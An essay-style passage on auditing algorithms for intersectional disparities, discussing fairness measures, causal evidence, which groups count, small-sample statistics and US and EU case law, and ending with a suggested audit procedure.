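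To decide whether a disparity found by a rule such as "married and male" or "non-US patient treated late" is unfair, people have to choose a fairness measure, find out why the gap exists, and explain why this grouping matters.

### Choosing a measure

Suppose half of the older women who apply to a bank would repay a loan, compared with three-quarters of the other applicants. In both groups, the bank approves 70% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would not.

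| Measure | Older women | Everyone else | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 40% | 55% | The bank disadvantages older women |
| Approval rate among people who would repay | 70% | 70% | The bank treats both groups alike |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 87.5% | 95.5% | The bank is more lenient towards older women |

More data would not settle the disagreement, because all three rows describe the same decisions. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) includes statistical parity in the known conflict between calibration and equal error rates.

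*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests choosing by asking what gives people an equal moral claim to a good decision. If J is the feature that determines the claim, A the group and U the benefit a person receives, the auditor compares

E(U | J = j, A = a)

across groups, so that only people with the same value of J are compared with one another. If the ability to repay creates the claim to a loan, the second row of the table is the right one and the gap disappears. If the money were an emergency grant, repayment would be irrelevant and the first row would matter. A critic could also object that older women repay less often because employers underpaid them for decades, so that equal treatment now passes on an earlier injustice. The formula forces an auditor to state which of these views the audit assumes, but it gives no reason to prefer one.

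Some measures have a political position built in. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) defines a score, ε, as the logarithm of the largest ratio between the outcome rates of any two subgroups. Approval rates of 60% and 30% have a ratio of 2, so ε is about 0.69. A variant subtracts the ε in the training data to count only the bias the algorithm adds. Under this variant, a model that exactly reproduced the higher incomes of married men in the census records would score zero. Foulds and colleagues describe the variant as slightly more politically conservative.

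### Association and cause

Von Zahn and colleagues warn that ALD finds associations, which may come from factors missing from the data, and that it does not show at which stage of development a bias arose. They say only randomised controlled trials can establish causes.

An auditor with access to the classifier can submit the same applications twice, changing only the applicant's sex. If the outputs change, the classifier uses sex. If they don't, it may still use a related predictor, such as a career break.

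An auditor who has only the logged outputs needs a statistical substitute, such as CONDOR, which Ferrara describes for rankings. CONDOR takes the ranking and the protected attribute, removes the part of each that task-relevant features can predict, and tests whether what remains of the two is still related. If women still rank lower than men with the same qualifications and experience, that is stronger evidence of bias than a raw gap, although an unrecorded qualification could still explain the difference.

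Someone also has to decide which features count as relevant. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) argues that a debate about fairness makes little sense until the participants say what kind of thing a group such as "women" is. The answer affects how an auditor measures a disparity. If sex is just an entry in a record, the auditor can hold career breaks constant and measure the remaining gap. But if being a woman in a given society includes being expected to take those breaks, holding them constant removes part of the disadvantage under study.

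Equal outcomes can also hide unequal reasoning. A model might favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel. To detect this, Ferrara calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision and trains a second model to predict people's group from those contributions. If its predictions are better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the first model treats the groups differently. Popoola and Sheppard are more sceptical of such methods, citing research in which developers deliberately built models for which common explanation tools gave misleading results. They also argue that observational data cannot establish that a model's reasoning is fair without causal assumptions.

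A disparity can be harmful even when its cause is innocent. The model that underestimated the risk for late-treated patients outside the United States may simply have failed to capture an interaction. If a hospital used the score to ration care, the mistake would still harm those patients.

### Attributes that nobody recorded

A search cannot find a disparity along an attribute that is missing from the data. Von Zahn and colleagues give sexual orientation as an example and note that this limitation applies to every existing tool of this kind.

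Sometimes the system has no category for the affected group. Kong (2022), in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, discusses airport body scanners in the United States, whose operators had to select "male" or "female" for each traveller. The researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary, described triggering an alarm whichever button the operator pressed. Costanza-Chock discovered the problem by going through the scanner, but an auditor could not compare false alarm rates for nonbinary travellers, because the records did not identify them.

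The hint that a related predictor offers is usually weaker than the real disparity. Suppose a bank approves members of an ethnic minority 20 percentage points less often than other people, but has no record of ethnicity. The minority makes up 60% of applicants in one district and 10% elsewhere. If nothing else differs, the approval rate in that district will be lower by

20 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 10 points.

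The visible gap is half the size of the real one, so detecting it requires a sample about four times as large. If the minority made up the same share of every district, there would be no visible gap.

The hint is also ambiguous, because a bank that penalised low incomes could produce the same 10-point gap. A voluntary survey or interviews with rejected applicants could help distinguish between the two explanations.

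### Which groups count

Philosophers disagree about whether only certain groups can suffer discrimination, and the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics (2017) lists this as an open question. The disagreement matters more for an automated search than for a fixed list of groups, because a search can return sets of people that nobody has thought of as a group.

#### Socially salient groups

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard view is that discrimination must involve a socially salient group. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defines a group as socially salient if membership in it matters to how people interact across a wide range of social contexts. Groups defined by race, religion or gender qualify in any modern society, but groups defined by toenail length typically would not.

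The view is attractive because harms accumulate. Someone rejected by one employer because of race is likely to be treated similarly by landlords, banks and other employers, whereas someone rejected for having long toenails can apply elsewhere. By this standard, a disparity against older women raises a question of discrimination, but one against married applicants aged 37 to 44 in two postcodes does not, however small its p-value.

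Widely used algorithms weaken this argument. If most lenders buy the same credit score, a trait with no social meaning can shut people out everywhere, and its effects accumulate much as those of race do. Which groups are socially salient also changes over time. Kong points out that legal protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is relatively new, so an auditor who relies on the groups a society already recognises may miss the same groups that society overlooks. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson rejects the salience requirement altogether.

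*A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) takes a middle position. It treats a group as relevant if the group represents a plausible cause of inequality in the outcome or the prediction in that setting. In a sexist society, gender would qualify. This test makes it harder to draw arbitrary boundaries just to equalize the figures, and it could admit an unfamiliar group, such as patients whom a hospital treats late. But people can think of a plausible cause for almost any subgroup once they have seen the result. An auditor using this test should write down the expected causes before the search, or test them afterwards on other evidence.

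#### Groups created by algorithms

Wachter (2022) argues for protecting a much wider range of groups in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*. Companies already sort people into categories such as dog owners, gamers and "sad teens" to target advertisements and set prices. Other groups are based on mouse movements or pixels in an image and have no description that a person could understand.

Wachter concedes that these groups rarely meet the usual tests for protection. Most have no shared history of oppression, and the people who use the algorithm need not regard the members as inferior. But the members can lose the same things as victims of ordinary discrimination, including loans, jobs and control over their own plans. Unlike a student who knows that a university wants good grades, an applicant rejected for a pattern of mouse movements cannot learn the rule or act on it, so in practice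 the trait is as fixed as an inborn one.

Wachter calls this artificial immutability and names five sources of it: opacity, vagueness, instability, involuntariness and invisibility, and the lack of a social concept for the group. Good decision criteria should be stable, transparent, empirically coherent and ethically acceptable.

This argument applies too broadly, because every selection rule disadvantages somebody and a search with enough predictors will nearly always find a group description that fits them. The case for unfairness then depends entirely on whether the organisation can justify its criteria. Wachter's standards help with that, but they apply to the decision system as a whole and don't distinguish between subgroups.

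Applying Wachter's theory to audits raises another problem, because the theory concerns groups that a decision system uses, while a leaf in an audit tree is a group that the auditor's search created. The classifier may never have used that group's boundaries, so to claim artificial immutability, the auditor would have to show that the classifier's own criteria produced the disparity.

#### Structures of power

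Kong objects to equalising rates across subgroups at all. In Kong's view, intersectionality is mainly about how racism, sexism and other forms of oppression work together, and only secondarily about combinations of attributes.

Face recognition illustrates the difference. Kong cites a study by Buolamwini and Gebru in which commercial systems misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of Black women and at most 0.3% of white men. Defining finer groups does not explain why the image collections contained so few Black women. Kong points to the unnoticed assumptions of the workers who gather the images, their weak position in the labour market and the lack of diversity among developers. A company could equalise the error rates without changing any of these conditions.

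This argument gives researchers good reason to go beyond the table, but not to skip making it. The evidence for the problem came from comparing four cells, and without that comparison the companies could have pointed to their overall accuracy. Kong asks researchers to study categories in relation to power, not to abandon them. Foulds and colleagues also base their measure on the idea of interlocking systems of oppression, so they and Kong differ less about the goal than about how much a measure can contribute to it.

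Kong's second objection is that splitting groups has no natural stopping point and eventually leads to single individuals. Kong imagines a company where Asian men with work visas and degrees from East Coast universities did well, while Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees did not. A hiring algorithm trained on those records would favour the first group. The figures don't show whether the second group needs protection or was merely unlucky.

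Kearns and colleagues avoid splitting groups endlessly by considering only groups large enough to measure. Kong replies that this choice is also arbitrary, since oppression can itself be the reason a group is rare in the data. The objection is correct if an auditor treats groups too small to measure as not entitled to protection. It is much weaker if the auditor treats size only as a limit on what the data can show and looks for other evidence about the people left out.

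Kong also denies that equal rates are enough for fairness, so on this view an audit that finds no disparity does not prove a classifier fair. Suppose 30 white men and three Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy, and an algorithm admits a third of each group, ten men and one woman. A subgroup search would find no disparity. But by a 2016 estimate, only about 40 Black women had ever earned a philosophy doctorate in the United States, and Kong argues that fairness may require admitting two or all three of the women. Opponents regard a racial preference as unfair to the other candidates, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) largely prevents American universities from using one.

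#### Small groups

In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich and colleagues treat the choice and size of groups as a moral problem as well as a statistical one. They set out requirements for a solution and judge their own proposal, which is based on hypothesis tests, against those requirements. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky raise similar questions for developers, who must decide which attributes to include and what to do as the subgroups shrink.

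The usual statistical remedies all involve a moral choice. One remedy is to move a small group's estimate towards the average of a larger group. In New York's sample audit, the hiring tool selected 41.2% of 17 Native American women and 47% of all women. If the auditor gave the Native American women's rate a weight of 17/(17 + 50), or about a quarter, their estimate would become 45.5%. This adjustment is sensible if the tool treats Native American women much like other women, but otherwise it hides the kind of disparity intersectional audits are meant to find.

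Using a significance test also involves a choice, because the starting assumption is that there is no disparity unless there is enough evidence of one. A company may spend a few days reviewing a false alarm, but people may lose jobs or medical care because of a disparity it missed. When a review is quick and the possible harm is serious, it is reasonable to investigate on weaker evidence than the usual 5% threshold requires.

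### Combined claims in American and European law

In American federal law, the protected grounds depend on the statute. In employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also covers marital status and age. A disparity by marital status therefore involves a protected ground in lending, but not by itself under Title VII.

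Combined claims have gained acceptance since the General Motors case. In *Frappied v. Affinity Gaming Black Hawk* (2020), a federal appeals court allowed women over 40 who had lost their jobs at a Colorado casino to pursue a claim based on sex and age together. The court held that such plaintiffs must show that they were treated worse than men who share the additional characteristic. An auditor who wants to support such a claim should therefore compare older women with older men, rather than with everyone else as ALD does.

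American courts disagree about whether workers can base an age discrimination claim on a subgroup of the protected age range, which starts at 40. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), an appeals court let workers over 50 base a claim on figures for their group alone, although three other appeals courts had rejected such claims. The trial judge had excluded the workers' statistical evidence partly because their expert had tested several age groups without a Bonferroni correction. The appeals court held that this omission did not automatically make the evidence inadmissible.

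In a Title VII case based on unequal effects, the plaintiff must show a gap in outcomes and normally has to identify the practice that caused it. The employer can then defend that practice as job-related and necessary for the business. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but it did not repeal the statute, so workers can still sue.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a narrower view of combined claims in *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016). A pension scheme paid benefits to a surviving partner only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Parris, a gay man, was over 60 when Ireland introduced civil partnerships. The court found no discrimination by sexual orientation alone or by age alone. It held that combining the two grounds could not create a new category of discrimination, which would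 leave no remedy for a disparity that exists only in combination.

EU legislation has since made an exception for pay. Directive 2023/970, which member states had to implement by June 2026, recognises discrimination based on sex in combination with another protected ground. It does not require employers to collect data on grounds other than sex, so the data needed to detect such a disparity may not exist. Kanubala and Valera write that American and EU law often accept intersectional claims only if they can be broken down into single grounds. This is true of *Parris*, but not of *Frappied* or the pay directive.

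Groupings outside the lists have little protection in either system. In the *Kaltoft* case (2014), the EU court held that obesity is not a protected ground in employment, although its effects can amount to a disability. Wachter observes that the court has long resisted adding new groups. The European Convention on Human Rights is more open because its list ends with "other status" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), but its ban on discrimination applies only to the enjoyment of the rights in the Convention.

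A disparity across an unprotected attribute can still support a valid discrimination claim if that attribute stands in for a protected one. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), an electricity company had mounted its meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district. The EU court held that a shopkeeper there could complain of ethnic discrimination even though she was not Roma. An auditor who finds a disparity by postcode should therefore check who lives there before dismissing the disparity as legally irrelevant.

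### From a search result to a judgement

An organisation can defend its conclusions more easily if it works in this order:

1. **Search.** Before looking at the outputs, write down the reasons for the chosen measure and predictors, and ask people familiar with the system which attributes are missing from the records.
2. **Check on fresh data.** Even if the result holds up, call it a disparity, not bias or discrimination, until the later steps are complete.
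3. **Explain.** Compare people with an equal claim to the decision, resubmit altered cases if the classifier is available, and trace how the relevant data came to be recorded. List the explanations that remain and the evidence that would separate them.
4. **Judge with those affected.** Ask members of the subgroup whether the measure captures the harm they experience and whether the explanation matches what they know. Lawyers and domain experts should take part, and the organisation should publish its reasons.

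Von Zahn and colleagues let industry practitioners decide, case by case, how large a disparity is acceptable. That gives the final say to people whose employer may benefit from the system. Affected people don't need a veto, but they can challenge a justification that seems obvious inside the company.

The organisation can act before the last step. If a hospital's score appears to underestimate the risk of some patients, doctors can review those cases by hand while the investigation continues.
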